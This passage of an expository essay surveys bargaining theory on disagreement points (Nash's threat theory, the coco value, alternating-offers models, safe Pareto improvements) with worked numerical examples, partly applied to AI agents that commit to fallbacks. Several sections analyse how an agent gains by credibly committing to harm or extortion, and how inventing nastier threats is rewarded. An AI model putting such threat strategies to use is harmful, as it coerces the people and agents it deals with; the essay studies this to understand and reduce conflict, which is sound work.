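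Updateless decision theory doesn't remove the problem either. An updateless agent can avoid a commitment it would have rejected on reflection. But it may also deliberately ignore the other side's demands, because an agent that adapts to demands invites larger ones. If both agents do this, they are again playing simultaneous Chicken, and the more each expected the other to yield, the more it will insist.

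*Factors of extortion scenarios* reaches a similar result for agents that can read each other's source code. A would-be extorter might see that the target will refuse, and give up. It is just as plausible that the extorter verifiably commits to carrying out the threat, and that the target sees this and gives in. Being the better predictor may even be a disadvantage, because an agent that can't read its opponent can make a commitment that the opponent will read and have to adapt to.

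A common proposal is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones with a probability that rises with their unfairness. Suppose A thinks 6 is the fair price, which would give B 9. If B asks for 8 and A accepts with a probability just under 2/3, B receives 11 when A accepts and 5 when A doesn't, which averages slightly less than 9. B then gains nothing by asking for more than A thinks fair. To set this probability, A needs both Leave alone, to calculate the fair price, and Grab, to predict what B gets without a deal.

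This policy means B no longer gains by exploiting A, but it doesn't guarantee a deal. If B sincerely believes that 8 is fair and asks for it anyway, they fail to agree about a third of the time. DiGiovanni argues that the policy solves the whole problem only if nearly all the agents involved adopt it with the same idea of fairness, or if the other agent chooses its demand in response to yours. The other agent may refuse to do that for the same reason that you may refuse to respond to its demand. A shared decision theory doesn't ensure that agents adopt the policy with the same idea of fairness, because they can still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their reasoning.

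DiGiovanni also discusses a scheme of Yudkowsky's in which agents with different ideas of fairness make a series of concessions until they reach a deal that is wasteful but better than conflict. Each concession leaves the conceding agent worse off and the other no better off, so neither can gain by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness. However, an agent that is confident its opponent will back down may refuse to take part, because the scheme makes failure to agree less harmful and might encourage the opponent to demand more. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but to make the promise credible it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the scheme, which is again a counterfactual about bargaining behaviour.

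In the comments, someone objected that agents don't need such similar reasoning to avoid excessive demands. An agent might simulate its counterpart and find that it would reject a high demand, or learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair splits. DiGiovanni replied that an agent committed to a high demand could hope its counterpart reasons this way. Insisting on fairness against everyone is also risky if some agents have made such commitments. Both points seem right. Evidence that most agents want roughly fair splits would make conflict rarer, and DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. But that evidence wouldn't help two agents that each consider their own demand the fair one.

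The two also disagreed about whether competition would favour agents that refuse threats on principle. The commenter argued that an agent following causal decision theory would commit itself to behave like a follower of a more sophisticated theory, or else lose resources to those that did. DiGiovanni answered that competition rewards commitments that others can observe and react to, but doesn't reward acting on a commitment that would have been useful if anyone had known about it. In the running example, a policy of refusing benefits A if B learns of it before deciding what to do. If B has already made an irrevocable demand, A loses 6 by refusing and doesn't change what B does.

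In a later review of the post, DiGiovanni said that a new version would say more about why "equilibrium" is a misleading frame for these problems. When the commenter also asked why people should work on them now instead of leaving them to future AI systems, DiGiovanni replied that AI systems may come under pressure to commit before they have thought the problem through, and that developers might make bad commitments for them. An instruction to refuse all threats could be a bad commitment if two developers gave it to their systems with different ideas of what a threat is.

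## The baseline as what agents would do without a deal

Two developers who disagree about what counts as a threat could still agree on the factual question of what their systems would do if the talks failed. On a realist view of the disagreement point, what the systems would do determines the baseline. If B would grab, the disagreement point is (3, 5), regardless of what A thinks of grabbing.

The best argument for realism is that a deal needs consent, and each party compares the deal with what it expects to get otherwise. A baseline that differs from those expectations can lead to a deal that one party will refuse. Suppose B's help would raise A's payoff only to 8 instead of 17, so that the best total is 11. Measured from Leave alone, the surplus is 1 and the Nash solution is (6.5, 4.5). B will refuse this because it can get 5 by grabbing. Measured from Grab, the surplus is 3 and the solution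 is (4.5, 6.5), which both prefer to what would happen without a deal. With the original numbers, B accepts the solution measured from Leave alone, but only because the much larger surplus brings its payoff to 9.

Realism also gives the sceptic a reason why one counterfactual should matter more than the others. When A decides whether to accept an offer, it has to consider what would happen if it refused. That reason doesn't depend on a view about property or on a human feeling about inaction.

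A defender of non-interaction can give the partial reply that consent requires only that each party get at least its real no-deal payoff. One could still measure gains from (6, 4) and exclude any deal that gives B less than 5, which leaves (6, 5) when the total is 11. So the argument from consent shows that no-deal payoffs set a floor. A realist needs an account of how bargaining works to show that they are also the point from which the parties split the surplus.

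### Delay and breakdown

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties want to settle because they prefer an earlier deal to a later one, and in the other because the talks may break down after any refusal. Each model has a single perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither party could gain by changing its own at any stage of the talks. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, the outcome in both models approaches the Nash solution, but the right disagreement point depends on whether that pressure comes from delay or from the risk of breakdown.

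Suppose that each refusal carries a 10 percent chance that the talks collapse, in which case B grabs. A makes the first offer. If B refuses, it has a 10 percent chance of ending up with 5 and a 90 percent chance of making the next offer. A therefore has to offer B about 10.7 and keeps about 9.3. If the chance of collapse is only 1 percent, the split is about (9.03, 10.97), and the advantage of going first almost disappears. As the chance of collapse approaches zero, the split approaches (9, 11), the Nash solution with Grab as the disagreement point. Although the talks never collapse, the payoffs after a collapse affect the deal because they determine how much each party risks by refusing.

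In the delay model, talks can continue indefinitely. Suppose the payoffs in the running example are monthly, so A and B receive something while they bargain. If B leaves A alone in the meantime, A gets 6 a month and B gets 4. Each refusal postpones the gains from a deal. If A and B are equally patient and can reply quickly, they settle on (11, 9).

Real talks can involve both kinds of pressure. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a later survey by Binmore and colleagues, places the disagreement point at the payoffs the parties could expect if both refused every offer until something interrupted the talks. In the running example, this is an average of the payoffs during the talks and the payoffs after a collapse, weighted by the discount rate and the rate of collapse. Suppose A and B each discount the future by 1 percent a month, and the talks have a 1 percent chance of collapsing each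 month. The disagreement point is then halfway between (6, 4) and (3, 5), at (4.5, 4.5), and the deal is (10, 10).

The disagreement point isn't always enough to predict the price, because a more patient party gets more of the surplus. In the delay model with an impasse at (6, 4), if A discounts the future twice as fast as B, A gets only a third of the surplus of 10. The deal is then about (9.3, 10.7) instead of (11, 9), even though the baseline is the same and B makes no threats.

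### What a party can do without leaving the table

A party receives its impasse payoff while talks continue, but it can take an outside option only by ending them. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, illustrates the difference with a house sale. The owner can live in the house while negotiating, so the benefit of living there is an impasse payoff. An offer from another buyer is an outside option, because the owner can't collect the money without ending talks with the first buyer.

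In the running example, suppose B leaves A alone during the talks but could end them by going to work for somebody else. A would then still have 6. The table compares the deals that result from treating B's outside option as a floor with those that result from treating it as B's disagreement payoff.

| B's outside option | Deal if it is a floor | Deal if it is B's disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|
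| None | (11, 9) | (11, 9) |
| 7 | (11, 9) | (9.5, 10.5) |
| 10 | (10, 10) | (8, 12) |

As in the earlier example of splitting a dollar, an outside option that acts as a floor matters only if it is worth more than what B would get by staying, which is 9 here. If the other employer offers B 10, A has to match that offer but doesn't have to add half of the remaining surplus. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) reports a laboratory test in which this principle predicted deals better than the conventional method of splitting the difference.

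The distinction can be worth a lot of money. In an example that Wickelgren adapts from a court case, a mining company has promised to restore the topsoil on a farmer's land. The work would cost the company $30,000 but be worth only $8,000 to the farmer, so both would gain if the farmer accepted money instead. If restoration is the disagreement outcome, the Nash solution splits the $22,000 saving equally and the farmer gets $19,000. But once the soil is restored, nothing is left to negotiate, so restoration is an outside option. The company spends nothing during the talks, and it can offer $8,000 and wait, because the farmer gains nothing by insisting on the soil. A supplier with a long-term contract to sell coal is in a stronger position. It keeps earning from the contract while the buyer negotiates to end it, so those earnings are part of what it gets during an impasse.

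This makes "carrying on as before" matter in bargaining because of timing. Suppose B has been leaving A alone and continues to do so while they talk, and a grab would end their dealings for good. Grab is then an outside option worth 5 to B. B can get 9 by staying, so the option doesn't affect the deal, which is (11, 9). The defender of non-interaction wanted this result, and it doesn't depend on A's rights or anyone's intuitions.

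The result changes if B can grab from A every month and still negotiate. B prefers 5 to 4, so it grabs during the talks. The impasse payoffs are then (3, 5), and B gets 11 from the deal. The impasse payoffs are also (3, 5) if B was already grabbing when the talks began and both agents carry on as before. Timing therefore supports the non-interaction baseline only when the agents have been leaving each other alone and neither can profit from interfering while they negotiate.

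The outside-option principle also depends on when a party may leave. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore and colleagues report that Avner Shaked studied a different rule, under which a party can leave after the other side refuses its offer. It can then present its offer as final, and the other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others. Shaked had in mind markets where people make binding deals quickly by telephone. Software agents that can make a binding offer and move on within a second may be closer to that case than to two people haggling face to face. Binmore and colleagues also find it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, using a somewhat different model, reached very different conclusions about outside options.

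### Threats from groups

*Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) also separates threats from the disagreement point, without relying on timing. It considers bargaining among several players, some of whom could leave together and make their own deal. Each player has a disagreement payoff, which it receives if no group forms. A group's threats are the payoffs its members could get by leaving, and the group blocks a proposed deal if one of these threats would give every member more. The solution is the unblocked deal with the largest product of gains over the disagreement payoffs, so threats can rule out deals but don't change the baseline from which gains are measured.

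In one of their examples, three players can share 1 if they all agree, and players 1 and 2 can get 0.8 without player 3. No other group can get anything, and every disagreement payoff is 0. Players 1 and 2 threaten to leave and split the 0.8 equally, getting 0.4 each. An equal three-way split would give them less, so they would block it. But a deal can prevent this by giving just one of them 0.4, because that player then has no reason to leave. The solutions are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). If the disagreement point instead gave 0.4 each to players 1 and 2, only 0.2 would remain to share, and player 3 would get about 0.07.

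Most of Ray and Vohra's axioms are close to Nash's. The new one applies when a solution chooses between two unblocked deals. It requires that there be some way of scaling up both deals, with the threats unchanged, so that the solution still chooses the same one. Their result depends on this axiom, though it looks mild. They construct a rival solution that subtracts an average of the threats from each player's payoff, and it satisfies every axiom except this one. Someone who wants to subtract threats can therefore reject this axiom and keep the rest.

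Ray and Vohra let whoever applies their theory decide whether a player's payoff from going off alone equals its disagreement payoff or exceeds it. Their axioms are therefore compatible with treating B's grab as the disagreement point, which gives (9, 11), or as an outside option with the disagreement point at Leave alone, which gives (11, 9). A revised version, Vohra and Ray (2025), *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, allows one group's actions to affect other groups. Each group bargains internally in the same way, but the groups deal with one another noncooperatively, so the realist's question about behaviour without a deal arises again between groups.

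### Falling back on an equilibrium

Anyone using the models of delay and breakdown has to specify what agents do while they disagree or after talks collapse. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor, proposes a general answer. The agents fall back on a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that may use a shared random signal and that no agent can gain by leaving alone. They then split the surplus over that plan equally.

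Diffractor proposes this as an alternative to the coco value, whose baseline is a contest in which each side maximises its own payoff minus the other's. In such a contest, an agent may choose an action that is bad for itself because it expects the other side to give in, and it will regret that choice if the talks fail. A correlated equilibrium avoids this, because each agent's part of the plan is its best response to the other's. In the running example, Grab is the only such plan, so the deal is (9, 11). The proposal removes B's incentive to threaten harm that would also hurt B, but it doesn't protect A from a theft that would benefit B.

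A Nash equilibrium would serve the same purpose, but correlated equilibria are easier to work with. A mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which makes the set of possible fallbacks easier to analyze. Computers can also find a correlated equilibrium quickly, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium can be very hard.

Diffractor describes two big problems with the proposal. One is that a game usually has many correlated equilibria, with no principled way to choose among them. In the example of the unclaimed ore deposit, if the agents toss a fair coin to decide who mines, each expects 7, and neither gains by ignoring the result. But a plan under which A always mines is also an equilibrium and gives (10, 4), and a biased coin can give any point between (10, 4) and (4, 10). All of these fallbacks share out the full 14, so there is no surplus left to split, and the agents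 can only dispute which fallback to use.

The other problem arises with more than two agents. Diffractor would then divide the surplus by the Shapley value, which depends on what each possible coalition would earn by itself. That in turn depends on whether the agents outside it unite against it, act separately or fight among themselves, and the proposal doesn't determine which to assume.

A commenter who sympathises with updateless decision theory objected to the premise. For an updateless agent, a harsh fallback can be part of the best policy if it leads to better deals. As with a policy of refusing threats, this works only if the other side learns of the policy in time to respond.

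One commenter also argues that the disagreement point should reflect what really happens when bargaining breaks down. As in the argument from consent, the reason is that a realistic baseline helps ensure that a deal improves on the real alternative. But if the parties reach agreement, nobody observes the conflict they avoided. The commenter suggests assuming that some talks will fail and using the observed results of those failures.

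This would help, but the failures might not be representative. If the agents that fail to agree are mostly stubborn or spiteful, their conflicts will be worse than the ones other agents avoided. The causally disconnected agents discussed earlier also can't use failed talks as a guide. Treutlein suggests the Nash equilibrium as a default for them, but acknowledges that it may not be the right disagreement point.

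### Improving on a default that nobody can identify

The economists' models and Diffractor's proposal both require someone to work out what would happen without a deal. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer found a way to avoid this in some cases. In 2022 they introduced safe Pareto improvements, changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off no matter how they would have played the original. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they imagine a friend who chooses which game Alice and Bob will play. The friend may be able to tell that one game will turn out better than another without knowing how Alice and Bob would play either.

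This baseline suits people who delegate bargaining to AI agents. The people can agree to change what their delegates' choices lead to, while the delegates choose as they would have anyway. The default is however the delegates would ordinarily play.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, but this is always worse for that player than swerving, so it does not affect how they would play by default. Before playing, the players agree to choose between two tokens, one standing for Dare and one for Swerve, and commit to real actions and payments that depend on the tokens chosen.

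| Choices or tokens | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| First dares, second swerves | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| First swerves, second dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

If the first player's token is Dare and the second's is Swerve, the second player concedes, which gives (8, 0), and the first then pays 3. If both tokens are Dare, the players use a lottery in which both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

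Every payoff with tokens is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This keeps the relative sizes of the possible gains and losses the same, so a player with the same beliefs about the other has the same reasons to choose each token as to choose the corresponding action. Both can therefore agree to the change even if each expects the other to swerve, or if they have no idea what would happen, although they might be unable to agree on a particular outcome in that situation. The guarantee depends on players treating two games with the same structure in the same way. This is plausible for two copies of a well-tested program, but less plausible if an agent takes a smaller crash less seriously.

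The method doesn't work for some disputes, such as the earlier one over the price of B's help. There, the agents get (3, 5) if both insist, and every other outcome already shares out the maximum of 20. A safe improvement can't change those other outcomes. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged for each agent leaves all of them unchanged, so (3, 5) stays the same too.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider a version with an outsider, which could help here. A and B agree that B will help even if their tokens show that both insist. In that case, A keeps 3, B keeps 5, and the outsider gets the other 12. An outsider who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that both will insist expects to receive 1.2, so might pay 1 in advance for the contract. If A and B split that payment equally, each gets 0.5 more in every case, and their incentives to insist or yield don't change.

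*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, considers renegotiation between agents that bargain through computer programs. The programs work out what their default versions would have done and, if the result would have been inefficient, replace it with one at least as good for both agents. For example, if A and B both insist on their price, A could pay B 2 to leave it alone, which gives (4, 6) instead of (3, 5). Leaving each other alone without a payment would not be a safe improvement, because B would get 4 instead of 5. What counts as an improvement therefore depends on the default, even when the default is theft.

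Unlike the tokens, this renegotiation changes the agents' incentives. An agent that insists now loses less if the other side insists too. A does better by insisting if it thinks B is more than 83 percent likely to yield, down from about 86 percent, and B's threshold falls from 80 to 75 percent. If the agents respond by insisting more often, they are no longer playing the default that the renegotiation was supposed to improve on.

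### Agents that choose their fallback in advance

The alternating-offers models exclude most commitments because Binmore and colleagues doubt that people can bind themselves to a final offer. Advanced AI systems might be able to. DiGiovanni (2026) describes how this could work in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems.

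In the model, two agents each commit to a program that will bargain for them. Once each knows the other's program, they credibly report their demands and what they will do if the demands are incompatible, such as leaving the disputed resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly, and if the agents lock in incompatible demands, they do what they said they would. This removes much of the difficulty about unobserved conflicts, because both agents know what would happen if bargaining failed, even if it never does.

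Before that stage, each agent can commit to part of a program, take time to think or develop new abilities, and control what it learns about the other. An agent might refuse information about the other's commitments, to discourage the other from committing to a high demand. Diffractor's proposal requires each agent's fallback to be a best response to the other's. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents predict each other accurately or reach an equilibrium, so this isn't guaranteed.

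Failure to reach a deal may also have more than one possible outcome. A comment on the forum version of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two agents that each commit to taking 51 percent of a resource. Each destroys part of the other's share in proportion to its own shortfall, instead of fighting over the whole resource. Under the commenter's rule, both end up with 47 percent. With commitments like these, the result of disagreement depends on the demands, so it can't be a fixed baseline for calculating them.

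Realism and no-deal play also give different baselines when agents can commit. If B can choose its fallback in advance and prove that it will carry it out, then B's commitment determines what would happen without a deal. With equal division of the surplus, B gets 9 if it commits to leaving A alone, 11 if it commits to grabbing and 11.5 if it commits to harming A. B would never harm A for its own sake, but once B has committed to doing so, a realist has to accept (0, 3) as the disagreement point, because that is what would in fact happen without a deal.

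## The baseline as the outcome of the strongest threats

In Nash's 1953 theory, the parties choose their own disagreement point, so the theory begins with B's incentive to commit to harm.

### Choosing a fallback for its effect on the price

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) summarises the theory as a two-stage game. In the first stage, each player independently commits to a threat, which is what it will do if there is no deal. The two threats determine the disagreement point. In the second stage, the players receive the Nash solution relative to that point. Each player knows this, so it picks the threat that gives it the highest final payoff.

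Nash showed that this game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs. The second stage always ends in an efficient deal, so when one player gains by changing its threat, the other loses.

In the running example, only B has a threat to choose, because A can do nothing except pay. When the agents can pay each other, A's final payoff is (20 + a − b)/2, where a and b are A's and B's disagreement payoffs. B therefore wants the threat that makes a − b as low as possible.

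| B's fallback | Disagreement point | A's payoff minus B's | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | (17, 3) | 14 | (17, 3) |
| Leave alone | (6, 4) | 2 | (11, 9) |
| Grab | (3, 5) | −2 | (9, 11) |
| Harm | (0, 3) | −3 | (8.5, 11.5) |
| A worse version of Harm | (−20, 3) | −23 | (−1.5, 21.5) |

With the original four moves, B commits to Harm and A pays 8.5 for B's help. As a fallback, Harm leaves B 2 worse off than Grab would, but it leaves A 3 worse off. Committing to Harm instead of Grab therefore raises B's final payoff by half the difference, or 0.5.

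In the last row, B can do much more damage, so A pays 18.5 and ends up with −1.5, although it would have 3 if B simply grabbed and they made no deal. B gets more than the 20 that the two can produce together. With non-interaction as the baseline, the deal is (11, 9) however much damage B could do.

A would agree to pay 18.5 only if it believed B was bound to carry out the threat. If A expected B to grab instead, it would refuse and keep its 3.

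### A formula for the strongest threats

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give a formula for the result when two players can pay each other. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. A's share is

½ × (the best total) + ½ × (the value of the contest over a − b)

In the contest, A tries to make a − b as large as possible and B tries to make it as small as possible. The contest's value is the result when both play as well as they can, randomizing their choices if necessary. In the running example the value is −3, so A gets 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. The contest is used only to measure how strong each player is and is never actually played. The weaker player compensates the stronger.

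In their main example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. If both sellers choose the same place, they split its customers equally. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2.

| | Second at airport | Second at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First at airport | (20, 40) | (40, 200) |
| First at beach | (100, 80) | (50, 100) |

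The best total is 240, with the first seller at the airport and the second at the beach. In the contest both go to the beach, where the first seller earns 50 less than the second. The coco value is 120 − 25 = 95 for the first seller and 120 + 25 = 145 for the second, and the second pays the first $55 to stay at the airport.

Both sellers would also go to the beach out of self-interest if they had no deal, so the strongest threats and no-deal play give the same baseline here. Non-interaction is a worse baseline, at least if it means that each seller gets what it would earn if the other did not exist. Alone at the beach, the first seller would earn 100 and the second 200, a total of 300, but only 240 is available. The threat baseline is hard to accept mainly in cases like the running example, where an agent can accept some harm to itself in order to do greater harm to the other.

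John Harsanyi extended Nash's theory to more than two players in 1963. In the version with payments, each possible group's worth is determined by a contest between that group and everyone outside it, and the Shapley value uses these worths to divide the total. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) provides axioms for the resulting value, which reflects the players' ability to threaten one another. With two players, the value is the same as the coco value.

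The extension can also reward bystanders, such as a guard, C, added to the running example. C can shield A from Harm without losing anything but can't stop a grab, and has no other stake. If Harm leaves A with 0, C's share is only about 0.17. If Harm leaves A with −20, C gets 3.5, A gets 2 and B gets 14.5. C earns this share, which is something like protection money, because it could either protect A or stand aside.

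### What the axioms require

Nash derived his solution in two ways, from a model of negotiation and from axioms. Kalai and Kalai object that the axioms in the early theories describe only how to divide the gains once the threats are in place. Their own axioms apply to the whole game. When both players know all the payoffs, five are enough:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the best total.
- Shift invariance: adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to its share.
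- Monotonicity in actions: losing an option never increases a player's share.
- Payoff dominance: a player who comes out ahead whatever the two do gets at least as large a share as the other.
- Redundancy: removing an option that only duplicates some mixture of a player's other options changes nothing.

The running example shows how these lead to threats. Whatever B does, A's payoff is at most 3 less than B's. If we added 3 to all of A's payoffs, A would always get at least as much as B, so by payoff dominance its share should be at least as large as B's. Without the added 3, A's share is at most 3 less than B's. The shares add up to 20, so A gets at least 8.5.

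The argument that B gets at least 11.5 relies on monotonicity, meaning that an agent's share can't fall when it gains an option or rise when it loses one. Suppose we give A a button that ends the game at (8.5, 11.5). A's share can't fall, and the best total is still 20, so B's share can't rise. If we then remove all of B's moves except Harm, B's share again can't rise. In the resulting game, B is 3 ahead whether or not A presses the button, so it must get at least 11.5. Neither change could have raised B's share, so B must also get at least 11.5 in the original game.

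None of the five axioms mentions threats, and each looks reasonable by itself. This is a better argument for the threat baseline than anyone in the 2010 exchange offered for non-interaction. Several theories also give the same result. According to Kalai and Kalai, the solutions that Nash, Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten, and Ehud Kalai with Robert Rosenthal proposed are all the same for two players who know the payoffs and can pay each other. However, someone who dislikes the conclusion can treat it as evidence against one of the axioms.

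### Carrying out the threat during the talks

Nash's theory assumes that B can bind itself to an action it would regret. Abreu and Pearce replace this assumption with a concern for reputation. In their model, two players play the same game every round and collect its payoffs until one accepts the other's terms in an enforceable contract. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type that won't back down. Rational players can pretend to be stubborn, and each then waits for the other to give in.

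To see why threats help, treat the payoffs in the running example as payoffs per round. Suppose A insists on 9, which offers B 11, and B insists on 11.5, which offers A 8.5. Each would get 0.5 more per round if the other gave in. What they lose by waiting depends on what B does in the meantime:

| B's action while they wait | A's loss per round from not accepting | B's loss per round from not accepting |
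|---|---|---|
| Grab | 8.5 − 3 = 5.5 | 11 − 5 = 6 |
| Harm | 8.5 − 0 = 8.5 | 11 − 3 = 8 |

If B grabs, it is in the weaker position because it loses more by waiting than A does, whereas A is in the weaker position if B harms it. When stubborn types are very rare, even a small difference like this in losses from waiting makes the weaker side give in almost at once. As the chance of meeting a stubborn type approaches zero, the players' payoffs approach those in Nash's theory, which here are 8.5 and 11.5.

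Harming A lowers B's own payoff in each round, but B has a reason to continue because stopping would reveal that it isn't stubborn. In the alternating-offers models discussed earlier, B had no reputation for stubbornness to protect, so it would do no more than grab while the talks continued.

*A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) strengthens the two-stage theory by formalising Nash's suggestion for choosing among its equilibria. It then applies similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, and finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's original setting.

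The reputation argument depends on what the players can find out about each other. In the 2007 model, stubborn players announce truthfully which stubborn type they are, so anyone who announces a tough position is either committed to it or a rational player who is bluffing. Wolitzky's *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts* (2011) drops the assumption of truthful announcements and adds soft types, who act tough at first but may give in later. A player facing a tough-looking opponent then has a reason to keep waiting.

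Wolitzky's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If the only stubborn type insists on 1, two rational players get 1 each. If soft types are nine times as common as tough ones, the two rational players could divide the total payoff of 2 in almost any way that gives each more than 0.1.

Abreu and Pearce's derivation therefore needs agents that can pass for stubborn types, and stubborn types that can't pass for one another. If AI agents could read all of each other's code, they would detect the bluff. If they could read none of it, they would be closer to Wolitzky's case. It isn't clear that real AI agents would fall in between. But if they can read code, B may not need to bluff, because it can show A a program that will carry out Harm, which is the commitment Nash assumed.

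### Paying agents to invent harms

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* objects to the coco value mainly because it encourages everyone to invent nastier ways to hurt each other. You benefit from having such an option even if you never use it. If you gain the power to do something that doesn't matter to you but that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not doing it.

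In the running example, the worse version of Harm raises B's share by 10, so B would spend up to 10 to develop it. Now suppose each agent can spend 8 on a weapon that could lower the other's payoff by 20 without further reducing its owner's. The payoffs below are coco values minus what each agent spends.

| | B doesn't buy | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't buy | (8.5, 11.5) | (−1.5, 13.5) |
| A buys | (10.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 3.5) |

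Each agent does better by buying the weapon whatever the other does, but if both buy, each has spent 8 and neither has gained an advantage. An arbitrator who used the coco value would settle the dispute efficiently but would give the agents a reason to waste most of the proceeds beforehand. If the arbitrator measured gains from Leave alone, a weapon would not change either agent's share, and neither would buy one.

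Diffractor rejects monotonicity in actions, objecting to the step in the proof that leaves B with Harm as its only action. Diffractor might pay a lot to someone whom bad luck had left with no option except to do harm, but would not pay as much to someone who had other options.

Diffractor's counterexample to the axiom is a game of Chicken in which one driver's car has no steering wheel. That driver can't swerve, so the other driver should. With the payoffs from the earlier version of Chicken, the driver without the wheel then gets 5. If both cars had wheels, the drivers would be in the same position, and each could expect only 3, the payoff when both swerve. Gaining the option to swerve therefore lowers the first driver's expected payoff by 2.

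But the coco value gives both drivers 3 in either case. The second driver can threaten not to swerve, and a crash would hurt both equally, so the missing wheel gives no advantage. The example therefore counts against the axiom only if the second driver can't commit to crashing, whereas the coco value assumes that each side can carry out its threats.

Dropping the axiom also creates a bad incentive. Under a rule that gives 5 to the driver without a wheel, drivers have a reason to remove their steering wheels. A rule could favor only drivers who, like Diffractor's, lost the wheel through no fault of their own, but it would then have to depend on how each driver's options came about.

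The rewards for new abilities aren't always harmful. Under Kalai and Kalai's sixth axiom, which covers games where players know different things, losing information never raises a player's share. In a second version of the hot-dog example, customers at the beach want 200 hot dogs on a sunny day and none on a cloudy one. Sunny and cloudy days are equally likely, and only the first seller knows which is coming. This knowledge raises the best average total from 240 to 260. The first seller's coco value rises from 95 to 115 while the second's stays at 145, so the first seller has the right incentive to learn the forecast. A good replacement for the coco value would keep this incentive but remove the reward for weapons.

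### The updateless reply

Diffractor also complained that an agent would regret a fallback like Harm if the talks failed. A commenter objected on updateless grounds that a harsh fallback can be part of the best policy. In the steering-wheel example, the commenter argued, a driver who has a wheel can still adopt the policy of going straight if bargaining breaks down. On this view, the coco value doesn't rely on an absurd hypothetical.

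The reply rebuts the claim that nobody could rationally choose Harm as a fallback. But A can have policies too, and Nash's theory allows only some of them. Each side can commit to a fallback, and the theory then assumes that both will split the surplus over those fallbacks. Under this assumption, A cannot commit to rejecting any deal that gives it less than 9, whatever B threatens, even though that policy would make the threat useless if B learned of it in time.

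Updateless reasoning can therefore support either making a threat or refusing to give in to one, depending on which agent's policy influences the other's. It leads to the coco value only if we also assume that agents can commit to threats but can't commit to ignoring them.

The same commenter also argued that using an equilibrium as the fallback gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain. This is true in the earlier case where B makes itself enjoy harming A. The deal in that case is (7, 13) under either rule, but B gains 2 from the change if the fallback is an equilibrium and 1.5 under the coco value. Since B gains under both rules, this is a weak argument for threats, and the commenter didn't think it was strong either.

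### Agents that never meet

The threat baseline is harder to interpret for the causally disconnected agents that Treutlein models, because they cooperate by evidential reasoning and have no negotiations that could break down.

Treutlein considers two candidates for the agents' disagreement point, a Nash equilibrium and the threat point. Under his main assumptions, the Nash equilibrium is the outcome in which all the agents pursue their own values where they are. Monotonicity in actions closely resembles an axiom that Treutlein reports from Nash's 1953 paper, under which limiting a player's possible threats can't make the game worth more to that player.

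Treutlein shows with an example that threat-based bargaining can leave a player worse off than in a Nash equilibrium. In the example, the first player chooses a row and the second chooses a column. They can agree on a lottery between outcomes but can't pay each other.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| Row 2 | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

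Without a deal, each player does best to choose its second option, which gives (3, 3). With that baseline, the Nash solution is (4, 4). But the second player can threaten to choose column 3, which would lower its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6. With the resulting threat point of (−3, 2) as the baseline, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 25 percent chance of (4, 4) and a 75 percent chance of (2, 5). The first player's average payoff is then 2.5, less than the 3 it would get without a deal.

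Treutlein proves that evidential reasoning doesn't rule out such a result. There are consistent beliefs about how the players' choices are correlated under which each player does best by going along with the threat-based compromise.

He has other reasons to doubt that the threat point is relevant. The threat point requires agents to commit to actions that aren't in their interest, which people often can't do credibly, and he thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. Threats should matter even less among agents that never communicate, since none of them makes any. But he grants that threats might matter to these agents for the same reasons that bargaining theory does. An agent that can imagine what another would demand can also imagine what the other would threaten.

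When there are three or more players, using the Nash equilibrium as the baseline can also lead some of them to make a deal without the others. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get (5, 5, 15) in the Nash equilibrium. The first two could cooperate and get 8 each, which would leave the third with 5. No outcome gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15. If the third player insists on at least 15, the first two will do better by making a deal without it.

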